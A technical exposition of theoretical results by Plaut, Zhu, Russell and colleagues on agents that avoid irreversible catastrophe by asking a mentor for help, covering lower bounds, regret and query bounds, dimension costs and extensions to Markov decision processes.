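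This problem is easy in ordinary online learning. Once an input lands in the interval and the agent sees the right answer, the agent knows roughly where the interval is and can make mistakes only near the two ends.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell make the problem hard by dropping local generalization. The payoff is 1 if the agent does what the mentor would do and 0 otherwise. Every mistake is therefore catastrophic, even right at the ends of the interval, which no value of $L$ allows.

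They again divide the line into $f$ sections and pick one at random as the mentor's interval. With the earlier numbers, the agent can ask in at most 1,000 of 31,600 sections, so it has about a 3% chance of finding the dangerous one. It can't expect to avoid that section either, since about 32 of the million inputs will land there.

If it hasn't found the interval, it has two options in the sections where it hasn't asked:

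- It can always take action 0, in which case the first input in the dangerous section causes a catastrophe.
- It can try action 1 somewhere, which is fatal unless it happens to have picked the dangerous section. The chance of that is about 1 in 30,600.

A catastrophe is therefore about 97% likely. For longer horizons, $f$ can again grow faster than the number of queries and more slowly than the number of time steps, and the probability of catastrophe goes to 1. Telling the agent the right answer after every step wouldn't prevent this, because its first mistake is already catastrophic.

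A similar argument appeared earlier in active learning, where a learner chooses which examples to ask about and tries to ask about as few as possible. Dasgupta, in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, divides the line into small intervals that each contain a share $\epsilon$ of the data. The correct rule is either 0 everywhere or 1 on exactly one of the intervals. Each answer of 0 rules out only one candidate, so a learner may need about $1/\epsilon$ answers, no better than asking about random examples. Dasgupta pictures the candidates as a star, with "always 0" at the centre and one spoke for each other candidate. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) uses a measure based on the same picture, the star number, which is roughly the largest number of spokes that a class allows. It is infinite for intervals, even though their VC dimension is 2.

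Thresholds, such as the distance at which a mentor brakes, are different because one answer can determine the right action for a large range of distances. An agent that faces uniformly random distances can ask whenever earlier answers leave any doubt. It will never make a mistake, will need fewer than 30 queries on average in a million steps, and doesn't need local generalization.

The same rule is useless for intervals. Until the agent finds the interval, any new input might lie inside it, so the agent would have to ask at every step. Local generalization is therefore not necessary for every simple policy class. But the proof shows that no guarantee can cover every class of finite VC dimension under smooth inputs without local generalization or something to replace it.

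### Number of mistakes and cost per mistake

Suppose we keep the mentor with one dangerous interval but restore local generalization with $L = 1$. The wrong action's payoff inside the interval can then fall no lower than it does in one of the triangular dips. If the agent is unlucky and never finds the interval, it still takes the wrong action about 32 times in a million steps, but each mistake now adds less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe on average.

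| Assumptions | Mistakes in a million steps | Average risk per mistake | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, but no limit on the mentor's complexity | about 484,000 | 0.0000079 | 98% |
| Simple mentor, but no similarity | the first is fatal | 1 | 97% |
| Both, and the agent never finds the interval | about 32 | 0.0000079 | 0.025% |

The agent's total extra risk is at most about the number of mistakes times the largest risk added by any one mistake. A simple policy class can limit only the number of mistakes, and similarity can limit only the risk each one adds, so the positive result of Plaut, Zhu and Russell depends on both.

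A wider interval would be more dangerous to overlook. If it covered 1% of the line, about 10,000 inputs would land in it, and the risk near its middle could be as high as 1 in 200. An agent that never learned about it would almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But the chance that 1,000 queries at random moments would all miss it is only about 1 in 23,000. Local generalization helps because it makes the intervals that are hardest to find the least harmful, whereas without it even a tiny interval can be very dangerous.

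### What the proofs don't say about typical environments

For these worst-case results, Plaut, Zhu and Russell choose a new set of payoffs, with more and narrower sections, for each run length and query budget. The results therefore don't describe a single world in which an agent is certain to fail eventually. In a fixed world with 31,600 sections, an agent that knew where the sections were could ask once in each and never make a mistake. Over a hundred million steps, it would ask on about 0.03% of them.

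Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman make a related point about Dasgupta's example in *The True Sample Complexity of Active Learning*. If the interval has a fixed width $w$, a learner that asks about random inputs will find it after roughly $1/w$ queries. It can then locate both ends quickly by binary search, which halves the remaining uncertainty with each answer. For any fixed interval, the pessimistic lower bound therefore disappears once the learner aims for high enough accuracy. If there is no interval, the learner has the right rule from the start.

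However, Balcan and colleagues separate finding a good rule from verifying that it is good, and the improvement applies only to finding it. A learner that has received only "0" answers may already be right, but it still needs about $1/\epsilon$ answers to confirm this to within an error of $\epsilon$. The improvement therefore helps less when mistakes are irreparable, because the agent has to decide when to stop asking, and any mistakes it makes before it finds the interval count in full.

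How much the proofs matter in practice depends on which of the two constructions is more realistic. The first seems far-fetched, because no competent driver or doctor has a policy that amounts to 31,600 unrelated coin flips. What they do in one situation is usually good evidence of what they would do in others. The second, a single rare exception, is much more plausible. A drug might be safe for almost everyone but fatal to patients with an uncommon enzyme deficiency, and a doctor who knew this would follow a policy that is simple to state but hard to discover by asking occasional questions. Letting the dangerous region shrink as the horizon grows isn't entirely artificial either, since longer runs reach rarer cases.

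Plaut, Zhu and Russell leave open whether finite VC dimension and local generalization are enough when an adversary picks every input, although they show that some classes with infinite Littlestone dimension remain manageable. They conclude that some assumption like local generalization is necessary, but they don't prove that local generalization is the only one that would work. They mention Bayesian inference, in which the agent starts with probabilities for different possible worlds and updates them, as one possible alternative.

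## How similarity limits the cost of each mistake

Plaut, Zhu and Russell get their positive result from a fairly simple algorithm. An ordinary online learner predicts what the mentor would do, which keeps mistakes rare. The agent then checks whether it has seen the mentor take the predicted action on a similar input, and asks for help if it hasn't. This distance check limits the harm from each mistake. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues later showed that any learner with a good enough guarantee can make the predictions, and they tightened the analysis.

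### One step of the algorithm

The agent keeps a weight for each policy the mentor might be following. It also keeps a list of precedents, which are inputs where it asked for help because they were unfamiliar, together with what the mentor did there. In the version by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, each time step goes as follows:

1. The agent sees the input and takes a weighted vote among the policies. If policies with 80% of the weight would brake, it proposes braking with probability 80%.
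2. It measures the distance to the nearest precedent where the mentor took the proposed action.
3. If that distance is above the familiarity threshold $\varepsilon$, or no such precedent exists, the agent asks the mentor, copies the mentor's action and adds the input to its precedents.
4. Otherwise it takes the action it proposed.
5. Whether or not the input was familiar, the agent also asks with a small fixed probability $k/T$, so it makes $k$ of these random queries on average. It uses the answers to update the weights. Every policy that disagrees with the mentor has its weight divided by $e \approx 2.718$, and the agent then rescales all the weights to add up to 1.

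The voting and updating amount to the Hedge algorithm, with whole policies in place of single actions.

Whether an input counts as familiar depends partly on the action the agent proposes. Suppose an agent is learning when to brake, and it asks the mentor for help unless it has seen the mentor take the proposed action at a distance within 0.001 of the current one. The obstacle is now at a distance of 0.52, and the agent proposes to drive on. The mentor braked at 0.5195, and the nearest distance at which the mentor drove on is 0.6, so the agent asks for help. If it had proposed to brake, it would have done so without asking.

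Besides the policy class, the agent has to know the horizon $T$ and the distances between inputs, but not how smooth the inputs are.

When there are more than two actions, Plaut, Zhu and Russell run a separate copy of the algorithm for each action, and each copy predicts only whether the mentor would take that action. The agent acts if no copy triggers a query and at least one copy predicts yes. Using separate copies multiplies the bounds on risk and on queries by the number of actions.

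### How often the agent proposes the wrong action

In the simplest case, the agent learns the mentor's action after every step. If the policy class is infinite, as it is for thresholds, the agent can't keep a weight for every policy, so it uses a finite set that contains a close approximation of each one. For a class of VC dimension $d$, $(41T)^d$ policies are enough for each approximation to differ from the original on at most $1/T$ of the input space. With smooth inputs, the approximation of the mentor's policy is then wrong with probability at most $1/(\sigma T)$ at each step, or at most $1/\sigma$ times on average over all $T$ steps.

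The weights do the rest. Let $N$ be the number of policies in the selection, each starting with weight $1/N$, and ignore the rescaling. If policies with a share $p_t$ of the weight are wrong at step $t$, then $p_t$ is also the agent's chance of proposing the wrong action. The update multiplies the total weight by $1-(1-1/e)p_t$, which is at most $e^{-(1-1/e)p_t}$. A policy that has been wrong $m$ times still has weight $e^{-m}/N$, and this can't exceed the total. Taking logarithms gives

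$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t \le \frac{e}{e-1}\,(m + \ln N).$$

The left-hand side is the expected number of wrong proposals. For thresholds with uniformly random inputs and a million steps, $\ln N$ is about 17.5, so the agent makes at most about 29 wrong proposals on average.

The number of policies affects this bound only through its logarithm, but it greatly affects computation. Thresholds need a selection of up to 41 million policies. With VC dimension 10, the number rises to about $10^{76}$, and no computer could store that many weights, although the bound on wrong proposals is still only about 280. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly for this reason.

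Now suppose the agent sees the mentor's action only at the $k$ random queries. As far as the learner is concerned, the run is just $k$ steps long. If a learner with full feedback makes at most $R(k)$ wrong proposals over $k$ steps, it makes at most that many on the steps with random queries. The agent settles on each proposal before it decides at random whether to ask, so these steps are a fair sample of the whole run. If it asks on one step in 32 and is wrong on 10 of those steps, it has probably been wrong about 320 times in all. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues prove that the expected number of wrong proposals is at most

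$$\frac{T}{k}\,R(k).$$

An adversary can't get around this by saving the hard inputs for steps when the agent doesn't query, because it can't predict which steps those will be.

When the agent asks a question because an input is unfamiliar, the learner ignores the answer. Those inputs are not a fair sample, so the proof would no longer hold if the learner used their answers. An engineer would probably want to use every answer, but the proof doesn't cover that.

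For the original algorithm, Plaut, Zhu and Russell used a result from *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (Russo, Celli and colleagues, 2024), which studies Hedge with occasional queries. If the agent asks at random with probability $p$, it makes at most $2\ln N/p^2$ more wrong proposals than the best policy in the selection. At $p = 3.2\%$, the factor of $1/p^2$ is about 1,000, while the later analysis has $T/k = 1/p$, which is about 32. The later analysis improves the bound by using the assumption that the mentor's policy belongs to the class, whereas the bound from Russo and colleagues holds even if every policy makes errors.

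Both analyses require reliable answers. The mentor may drive badly but must always show what they would really do. Russo and colleagues leave open the case where answers are right only somewhat more often than chance.

### What a wrong action can cost

Suppose the agent acts on its own at input $x_t$ and takes action $y_t$. The distance check guarantees a precedent $x'$ within $\varepsilon$ of $x_t$ where the mentor took that same action, so $y_t = \pi^m(x')$. Local generalization then limits how far the agent's payoff can fall below the mentor's:

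$$\mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \mu_t(x_t, y_t) \le L\,\|x_t - x'\| \le L\varepsilon.$$

No mistake can therefore add more than $L\varepsilon$ to the risk of catastrophe at that step. This bound holds at every step, not just on average, so it applies even if an adversary steers the agent into a mistake. If the agent asks the mentor because the input is unfamiliar, it copies the mentor's action and adds no risk.

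If the agent makes at most $M$ mistakes on average, its total extra risk is at most

$$L\varepsilon M.$$

This is the only place where the proof of the risk bound uses similarity.

The distance check also ensures that the agent can take a wrong action only within $\varepsilon$ of an input where that action would have been right. In the braking example, it can err only within 0.001 of the distance at which the mentor switches from braking to driving on.

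This is especially useful for rare exceptions, such as a narrow interval of blood test results for which a doctor departs from the standard treatment. An agent with a threshold of 0.001 asks about the first patient whose result is more than 0.001 inside the interval, because it has seen no patient with a result that close receive the standard treatment. It can miss the exception completely only if no patient's result is ever that far inside. Each error it makes nearer the edges causes a loss of at most $0.001L$.

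### From a product to a sum

Adding up the costs is not quite legitimate yet, because the chance of avoiding catastrophe is a product of payoffs. Plaut, Zhu and Russell fill the gap with a short lemma. If $a_1,\dots,a_T$ and $b_1,\dots,b_T$ all lie between 0 and 1, and each $a_t$ is at least as large as $b_t$, then

$$a_1 a_2 \cdots a_T - b_1 b_2 \cdots b_T \;\le\; (a_1 - b_1) + (a_2 - b_2) + \cdots + (a_T - b_T).$$

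They prove it by induction, but it also follows from changing the factors one at a time. Replacing $a_1$ by $b_1$ in the product of the $a$'s lowers the product by $a_1 - b_1$ times the remaining factors. None of those exceeds 1, so the product falls by at most $a_1 - b_1$. The same is true of every later replacement, so the total fall is at most the sum of the differences. For example, if the mentor is perfectly safe at two steps and the agent's payoffs are 0.9 and 0.8, the products differ by 0.28 and the sums by 0.3.

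Here $a_t$ is the mentor's payoff and $b_t$ is the agent's. A mentor who isn't optimal may sometimes be less safe than the agent, which would violate the condition $a_t \ge b_t$. At those steps, the proof lowers the agent's payoff to the mentor's. This can only understate the agent's performance, so the bound still holds.

The sum is a good approximation when the total is small. Once it exceeds 1 it is useless as a bound on a probability.

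In their conference slides, Plaut, Zhu and Russell define regret as the difference between the logarithms of the two products. The later paper uses the same definition. This measure is stricter than the plain difference when the mentor is unsafe. If the mentor has a 1% chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent has a 0.01% chance, the plain difference is less than one percentage point, but the difference between the logarithms is 4.6. The bound becomes $L\varepsilon M/\mu_0$, where $\mu_0$ is the lowest payoff possible in any situation, so the bound applies only if no action is ever certain to cause a catastrophe.

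### How often the agent asks

A smaller threshold makes each mistake less harmful, but it also makes more inputs unfamiliar. The rest of the proof limits how many questions this leads to.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell point out that two precedents can be within $\varepsilon$ of each other, because the agent may have a nearby precedent for one action but not for the action it proposes. Suppose the agent asks at a distance of 0.5 and the mentor brakes. At 0.5001 the agent proposes to drive on, finds no nearby precedent for driving on and asks again. The mentor brakes again, and the agent now has two precedents only 0.0001 apart.

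They avoid the problem by splitting the queries about unfamiliar inputs into two groups:

- **The proposal was wrong.** There can't be more of these queries than there are wrong proposals, and the proof has already bounded those.
- **The proposal was right.** Take two of these queries where the mentor took the same action. They must be more than $\varepsilon$ apart, because otherwise the earlier one would have been a precedent for the later one and the agent wouldn't have asked.

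Only a limited number of points can lie in a bounded space if they are all more than $\varepsilon$ apart. Balls of radius $\varepsilon/2$ around the points don't overlap, so their combined volume can't exceed that of a slightly enlarged version of the space. In $n$ dimensions a ball's volume is proportional to the $n$th power of its radius, so the number of points is at most proportional to $(D/\varepsilon)^n$, where $D$ is the largest distance between any two inputs the agent sees.

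With $A$ actions, the expected number of queries is therefore at most of the order of

$$k + \frac{T}{k}R(k) + A\left(\frac{D}{\varepsilon}\right)^n.$$

The input space itself may be unbounded. An agent that ranges more widely simply asks more.

### The rates

The designer now has to choose $k$ and $\varepsilon$ so that the total risk goes to zero while the number of queries stays sublinear. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell set the threshold to $T^{-2/(2n+1)}$ and obtain

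$$\text{extra risk: } O\!\left(\frac{dL}{\sigma}\,T^{-\frac{1}{2n+1}}\log T\right), \qquad \text{queries: } O\!\left(T^{\frac{4n+1}{4n+2}}\left(\frac{d}{\sigma}\log T + D^n\right)\right).$$

The $O$ means "up to a constant factor", and $d$ is the VC dimension or, for fully adversarial inputs, the Littlestone dimension. In the adversarial case $\sigma$ plays no role. (Their more general bound actually implies $\log^2 T$ in the risk, which makes no difference to the conclusion.)

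Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues choose $k = T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ and $\varepsilon = T^{-1/(n+1)}$, which gives

$$\text{extra risk: } O\!\left(L\,T^{-\frac{1}{2n+2}}\left(d\log T + \frac{1}{\sigma}\right)\right), \qquad \text{queries: } O\!\left(T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\left(d + \frac{1}{\sigma} + D^n\right)\right).$$

In the adversarial case, the $1/\sigma$ terms disappear. The extra risk in this case is the difference between summed payoffs. By the lemma, it also bounds the difference between the products when the mentor is optimal.

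In one dimension, the earlier risk falls as $T^{-1/3}$ with about $T^{5/6}$ queries. The later risk falls more slowly, as $T^{-1/4}$, because the agent asks less often, making about $T^{3/4}$ queries. With a Littlestone dimension of 1, $L = 1$ and a million steps, the constants are explicit enough to compare the two proofs directly. The earlier proof allows about 3,000 wrong proposals and a total extra risk of 0.3, with 100,000 random queries. The later proof allows 32 wrong proposals and a total extra risk of 0.03, with fewer than a third as many random queries.

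The following figures for smooth inputs use the later settings with $L = d = 1$. They set the unknown constants to 1 and leave out the $1/\sigma$ term, so they are only a rough guide.

| | 1 dimension, $T = 10^6$ | 1 dimension, $T = 10^{12}$ | 10 dimensions, $T = 10^6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity threshold | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.28 |
| Random queries | 31,600 (3.2% of steps) | 1 billion (0.1%) | 534,000 (53%) |
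| Queries about unfamiliar inputs | 1,000 | 1 million | 285,000 |
| Wrong proposals | 330 | 20,700 | 25 |
| Bound on total extra risk | 0.33 | 0.02 | 7 |

In one dimension, when the horizon grows from a million steps to a trillion, the number of wrong proposals rises about 63-fold. The total risk over the run still falls, because each wrong proposal adds a thousandth as much risk.

A risk bound of 0.33 isn't reassuring when the harm is irreparable, but a designer could get a lower bound from the same proof. At a million steps in one dimension, nearly all the agent's queries are random checks, and very few are about unfamiliar inputs. Reducing the threshold from 0.001 to about 0.00003 would lower the bound from 0.33 to 0.01 and raise the total number of queries from roughly 33,000 to 63,000.

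More generally, suppose the agent can afford about $Q$ queries of each kind. It then makes about $T/Q$ wrong proposals, and its threshold can be as small as $Q^{-1/n}$. Ignoring logarithms, the total extra risk is about

$$\frac{L\,T}{Q^{1+1/n}}.$$

The risk goes to zero only if $Q$ grows faster than $T^{n/(n+1)}$. In one dimension this is the square root of $T$, or 1,000 queries for a million steps. In ten dimensions it is $T^{10/11}$, or about 285,000 queries.

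### Why more dimensions are so expensive

The agent needs precedents throughout the part of the space it visits, and the number it needs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Spacing them about 0.1 apart along axes of length 1 takes 10 precedents on a line, 100 in a square and 10 billion in ten dimensions.

In the last column of the table, the agent makes random queries on 53% of steps and unfamiliar inputs may add up to another 28%, yet the bound on risk is still 7, which guarantees nothing. At this horizon, the agent might as well query on every step. Even these figures are optimistic, because they leave out the constant in the packing bound, which includes a factor of $3^n$, or about 59,000 in ten dimensions.

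A large $L$ delays the guarantee much more in high dimensions. Without the logarithm, the later bound on risk is $L\,T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. With $L = 10$, it falls below 1 after $10^4$ steps in one dimension and $10^{22}$ steps in ten. At a billion steps per second, $10^{22}$ steps would take about 300,000 years. With the logarithm, these thresholds rise to about $5 \times 10^8$ and $10^{70}$ steps.

These bounds allow for the worst case, and an actual agent might need far fewer questions because the packing argument counts only the inputs the agent sees. If a car's camera images have thousands of dimensions but vary in only a few ways, they may occupy a low-dimensional part of the input space, which far fewer precedents would cover. Only a designer who knew this in advance could also choose $k$ and $\varepsilon$ for the lower dimension.

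Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues suggest giving the agent a set of examples before it starts. It currently begins with none and has to collect them all by asking the mentor. Recorded decisions by human drivers or doctors could cover most ordinary situations, so that the agent asks only about unusual ones. Plaut and colleagues expect this to improve the bounds significantly, but they don't analyse it.

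### Buckets on a line

The proofs so far rely on a learner that makes few wrong proposals, and no such learner exists for thresholds when an adversary picks the inputs. Plaut, Zhu and Russell give a second algorithm for this case, which isn't designed to keep the number of mistakes small.

The algorithm works on inputs along a line and assumes that the mentor's policy divides the line into at most $K$ segments, each with a single action. A threshold has two segments. The agent doesn't need to know $K$ or $L$, and it keeps no weights for policies. It divides the line into buckets of length $1/g$, where $g$ is a number that depends on $T$, and follows three rules:

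- If an input lands in a bucket where it has never asked, it asks.
- If it has already asked in that bucket, it repeats the mentor's action from there.
- Once a bucket has been in use for $T/g$ steps, the agent splits it in half. One half keeps the old answer, and the agent asks again when an input first lands in the other half.

Take a million steps and $g \approx 31{,}600$, so that the agent splits a bucket after about 32 steps. With a threshold policy, mistakes can occur only in the bucket that contains the threshold. The first 32 can each cost up to $L/31{,}600$. After the split, the next 32 cost at most half as much each, then a quarter, and so on. However long this continues, the total is at most

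$$\frac{T}{g}\cdot\frac{L}{g}\left(1 + \frac12 + \frac14 + \cdots\right) = \frac{2LT}{g^2} \approx 0.002\,L.$$

Splitting is essential because, if the buckets stayed the same size, an adversary could aim every input at the one that contains the threshold. A million mistakes costing $L/31{,}600$ each would then add up to about $32L$.

For $K$ segments, Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that the extra risk is at most $2LKT/g^2$ and the number of queries is at most $(D+4)g$. If $g$ grows faster than $\sqrt{T}$ but more slowly than $T$, the extra risk therefore tends to zero and the number of queries grows more slowly than $T$, as they require. In the example, the extra risk is at most $0.004L$ and the number of queries is at most 158,000. These bounds have no hidden constants and hold however the inputs arise.

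The adversary can still win the halving game and make the agent choose the wrong action on nearly all of the million steps, but those mistakes soon do almost no harm.

This approach depends on having only one dimension, where the mentor switches actions at a few isolated points. In two dimensions, the switches happen along curves, which can pass through very many buckets.

### When the agent doesn't know how long it will run

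All these settings depend on the horizon $T$, but a self-driving car or a medical assistant may have no planned end date. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues write that standard doubling tricks remove the need to know $T$, and for the simplest of their models they cite Besson and Kaufmann (2018), *What Doubling Tricks Can and Can't Do for Multi-Armed Bandits*. An agent using such a trick starts with the settings for a short horizon and, each time that horizon ends, restarts with the settings for one twice as long.

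In ordinary online learning this works well. If the regret over $H$ steps is $\sqrt{H}$, each phase has about 1.4 times the regret of the one before, so the last few phases account for most of the total. The total over $T$ steps is at most about $3.4\sqrt{T}$, which is still sublinear.

When the goal is subconstant regret, the early phases contribute the most instead. In one dimension, each doubling reduces the bound on a phase's risk by only about 16%, ignoring the logarithm. The sum of the bounds over all phases is therefore finite, but it is several times the first phase's bound and doesn't go to zero. If the first phase lasts a million steps, the sum is about 2.6, which guarantees nothing. If the first phase lasts a trillion steps, the sum is about 0.15.

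A better schedule can't fix this, because when the mentor is optimal, the agent's total extra risk never falls as it keeps running. Suppose an agent follows the same rules whatever the horizon, and its total extra risk goes to zero as the horizon grows. Its total after a thousand steps can't be higher than its total after any larger number of steps, so it must be zero, and the agent would have to take no extra risk from the start.

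The doubling trick therefore preserves sublinear regret but not subconstant regret. An agent with no known horizon can still keep its total risk below some fixed level forever by starting with the settings for a very long run. This requires more supervision early on. In one dimension with uniformly random inputs, an agent that uses the settings for a trillion steps would ask for help on nearly half of its first million inputs.

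## When actions change the situations that follow

An agent can avoid catastrophe by doing nothing useful, like a self-driving car that never leaves the garage. The guarantees so far also compare the agent with the mentor only on the inputs the agent encounters, even if the mentor would have avoided those situations. A delivery robot that locks itself in a storeroom has no further regret by this measure, because the mentor couldn't get out either.

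*Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell, 2025) addresses both problems. It proves that an agent that avoids catastrophe in the earlier sense also does its job nearly as well as its mentor, provided that a version of local generalization holds for the effects of actions.

### Markov decision processes

The standard model of an agent whose actions have lasting effects is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the agent is in some state $s$, takes an action $a$, and earns a reward $r(s,a)$ between 0 and 1. The environment then draws the next state from a probability distribution $P(s,a)$. This distribution depends only on the current state and action, so anything from the past that affects what happens next must be part of the state.

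The reward measures how well the job is going, for example whether the robot has just delivered a parcel. In an MDP, a catastrophe is a move into states that the agent can never leave and where it earns little or no reward. The MDP has no separate measure of catastrophe.

In a communicating MDP, the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can eventually recover from any mistake. A multichain MDP can contain several regions that the agent can never leave, and an early action may decide which one it ends up in, as in Heaven or Hell. *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard, Mann and colleagues, 2019) notes that without outside help, sublinear regret is provably impossible in general multichain MDPs. For the same reason, *REGAL* (Tewari, 2012) considers only "weakly communicating" MDPs, where the agent can always get back to any state it could keep visiting in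 the long run.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell allow any MDP and never reset the agent. They compare two separate runs of $T$ steps from the same starting state, one by the mentor and one by the agent. Let $\hat{s}_t$ be the mentor's state at step $t$ and $s_t$ the agent's, and write $r^m(s)$ for what the mentor's action earns in state $s$. The regret is then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\big[r^m(\hat{s}_t) - r(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

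Now a robot that locks itself in a storeroom keeps losing reward for as long as the mentor would have been out delivering parcels. The aim is to keep both this regret and the number of queries sublinear.

### A small risk can cost a fixed share of the reward

Sublinear regret was too weak a standard for avoiding catastrophe, but it is much more demanding in an MDP with traps. Suppose an agent has to get through $T$ dangerous steps, during which it earns nothing. If it succeeds, it earns 1 at each of the next $T$ steps, and if a catastrophe happens, it earns nothing at all. Its regret is then

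$$T \times (\text{mentor's chance of success} - \text{agent's chance of success}).$$

This is sublinear exactly when the difference between the two chances goes to zero, which is the subconstant regret that Plaut, Zhu and Russell required. If the agent's chance of success stays one percentage point below the mentor's, it loses 10,000 units of reward when $T$ is a million and 10 million when $T$ is a billion.

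### Similar effects in similar states

Local generalization for transitions requires that for every pair of states $s$ and $s'$ and every set of states $X$,

$$|P(s, \pi^m(s), X) - P(s, \pi^m(s'), X)| \le L\,\|s - s'\|,$$

where $P(s,a,X)$ is the probability that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to a state in $X$. Both probabilities are about the state that follows $s$. The first applies if the agent takes the action the mentor would take in $s$, and the second applies if it takes the mentor's action from $s'$ instead. The largest difference between the two probabilities, over all possible sets $X$, is called the total variation distance between the two distributions over next states. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcomes in common.

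This assumption is stronger than it looks. Suppose a delivery robot works in a 100-metre corridor that ends at the top of a staircase, and its state is its distance from the top step. Driving forward moves it about 20 centimetres closer, and stopping leaves it about where it was. Either way, its exact position afterwards is random within a stretch of 10 centimetres. The mentor drives forward when the robot is at least 1 metre from the top step and stops when it is closer.

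The mentor keeps a good margin, since one more move forward from 99 centimetres can't cause a fall. With the cliff, a margin like this was enough for local generalization to hold for the chance of avoiding catastrophe, but here it isn't enough. From 99 centimetres, stopping leaves the robot 94 to 104 centimetres from the edge, and driving forward leaves it 74 to 84 centimetres away. These ranges don't overlap, so the total variation distance is 1, yet the nearest state where the mentor drives forward is 1 centimetre away. At 99.99 centimetres, that state is a hundredth of a centimetre away and the total variation distance is still 1, so no $L$ works.

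Total variation distance ignores how close together the two outcomes are and whether the difference between them matters. The measure is this strict because the theorem has to cover environments where a small difference in position determines everything that follows.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell accept that the assumption may fail when states describe only physical position, but they argue that it should hold for a sufficiently rich representation. Suppose a line is painted across the corridor 1 metre from the stairs, and the state has a second coordinate that is 0 before the line and 1 beyond it. States on opposite sides are then at least 1 unit apart, so $L = 1$ is enough. This works only because the representation changes where the mentor's action does.

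If any two actions always have clearly different effects, the assumption implies a gap of this kind wherever the mentor switches between them. An agent whose familiarity threshold is smaller than the gap then never takes a wrong action, because it asks the mentor whenever the nearest advice comes from the other side of the gap. The theorem is more useful when the effects of two actions converge where the mentor switches, as with two drugs that work about equally well for a borderline patient.

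### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues call this step their third reduction. The first two turn an ordinary online learner into an agent that avoids catastrophe, and the third shows that any such agent also earns high reward. It starts by splitting the regret in two:

$$\underbrace{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\big[r^m(\hat{s}_t) - r^m(s_t)\big]}_{\text{loss from worse states}} + \underbrace{\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\big[r^m(s_t) - r(s_t,a_t)\big]}_{\text{loss from worse actions}}$$

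The term $r^m(s_t)$ is the reward the mentor's action would earn in the agent's state. It appears in both parts and cancels out. If the robot is lying at the bottom of the stairs, where no action earns any reward, all its current regret comes from being in a worse state.

The proof bounds the loss from worse states by bounding how far the agent's states can drift from the mentor's, whether for better or worse. Let $\Delta_t$ be the largest difference, over all sets of states, between the mentor's chance of being in the set at step $t$ and the agent's. Both start in the same state, so $\Delta_1 = 0$. The difference can't grow while both follow the mentor's policy, so it grows only when the agent's action leads to a different distribution over next states than the mentor's action would have.

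With the algorithm from the previous section, that happens only when the agent makes a mistake, and each mistake adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to the difference. In the earlier example with a Littlestone dimension of 1, a million steps and $L = 1$, the agent makes at most about 32 mistakes on average. Each adds at most 0.001, so the difference never exceeds 0.032. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent loses at most 0.032 per step from being in worse states, or 32,000 units in a million steps.

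The general proof covers any agent that avoids catastrophe, however it works. It picks a set of states $X_t$ for each step and treats the probability of moving into that set as if it were the chance of avoiding catastrophe:

$$\mu_t(s,a) = P(s,a,X_t).$$

Local generalization for transitions ensures that these artificial payoffs satisfy the original assumption. The agent's guarantee holds simultaneously for all payoff functions that satisfy this assumption, so it covers the artificial ones. The agent's catastrophe regret is the summed difference between the mentor's payoffs and the agent's. If this regret is at most $R$, then $\Delta_t$ is at most $R$ at every step, so the loss from worse states is at most $TR$.

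This also explains why an agent that stays in the garage doesn't satisfy the guarantee. If the mentor drives to work, one of the artificial payoffs is the probability that the car will be on the road at the next step, and the parked agent scores badly on it. The guarantee ensures high reward because it covers every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. Avoiding disasters wouldn't be enough, since safe policies may earn very different rewards.

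If the reward function also satisfies local generalization, the proof can use the reward itself as the payoff, which limits the loss from worse actions to $R$. The total regret is then at most

$$(T+1)\,R.$$

The bound has a factor of $T$ because one wrong move can affect every later step. Regret is sublinear if $R$ goes to zero as $T$ grows, but if $R$ stays constant, the bound grows in proportion to $T$ and doesn't guarantee that average regret per step shrinks.

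### Why rewards can change abruptly

The final theorem drops the assumption that rewards satisfy local generalization. It would apply even if a robot earned 1 for putting a parcel exactly on a shelf and 0 for missing by a millimetre. A wrong action can lower the current reward by at most 1, so the loss from worse actions is at most the number of mistakes. In the example, this raises the bound on that loss from 0.032 to 32, which is still small compared with the 32,000 units the agent may lose from worse states. The transitions must still satisfy local generalization, because the effects of a transition can last for the rest of the run.

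With the same settings and number of queries as before, the regret is

$$O\left(L\,T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\left(d\log T + \frac{1}{\sigma}\right)\right).$$

In one dimension, the total loss grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$, so the average loss per step falls as $T^{-1/4}$. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues think theirs may be the first formal proof that an agent can earn high reward while relying on its mentor less and less, even if it starts out knowing nothing about a dangerous environment of unlimited size and is never reset. High reward here means nearly as much as the mentor earns, so an agent with a timid mentor may earn very little.

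In an MDP, the smoothness term $1/\sigma$ depends on how widely each action spreads the next state, and it can be large because physical systems tend to move gradually. The robot's next position always falls within a 10-centimetre stretch of the 100-metre corridor, so $\sigma$ is at most 0.001. With $L$ and the unknown constants set to 1, the bound on average regret is then above 1, and so guarantees nothing, for runs shorter than about a trillion steps. Any region that the agent can never leave must also fill at least a share $\sigma$ of the state space, so very small traps are possible only if $\sigma$ is also very small. Only policy classes with finite Littlestone dimension avoid the smoothness condition.

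### Earlier guarantees

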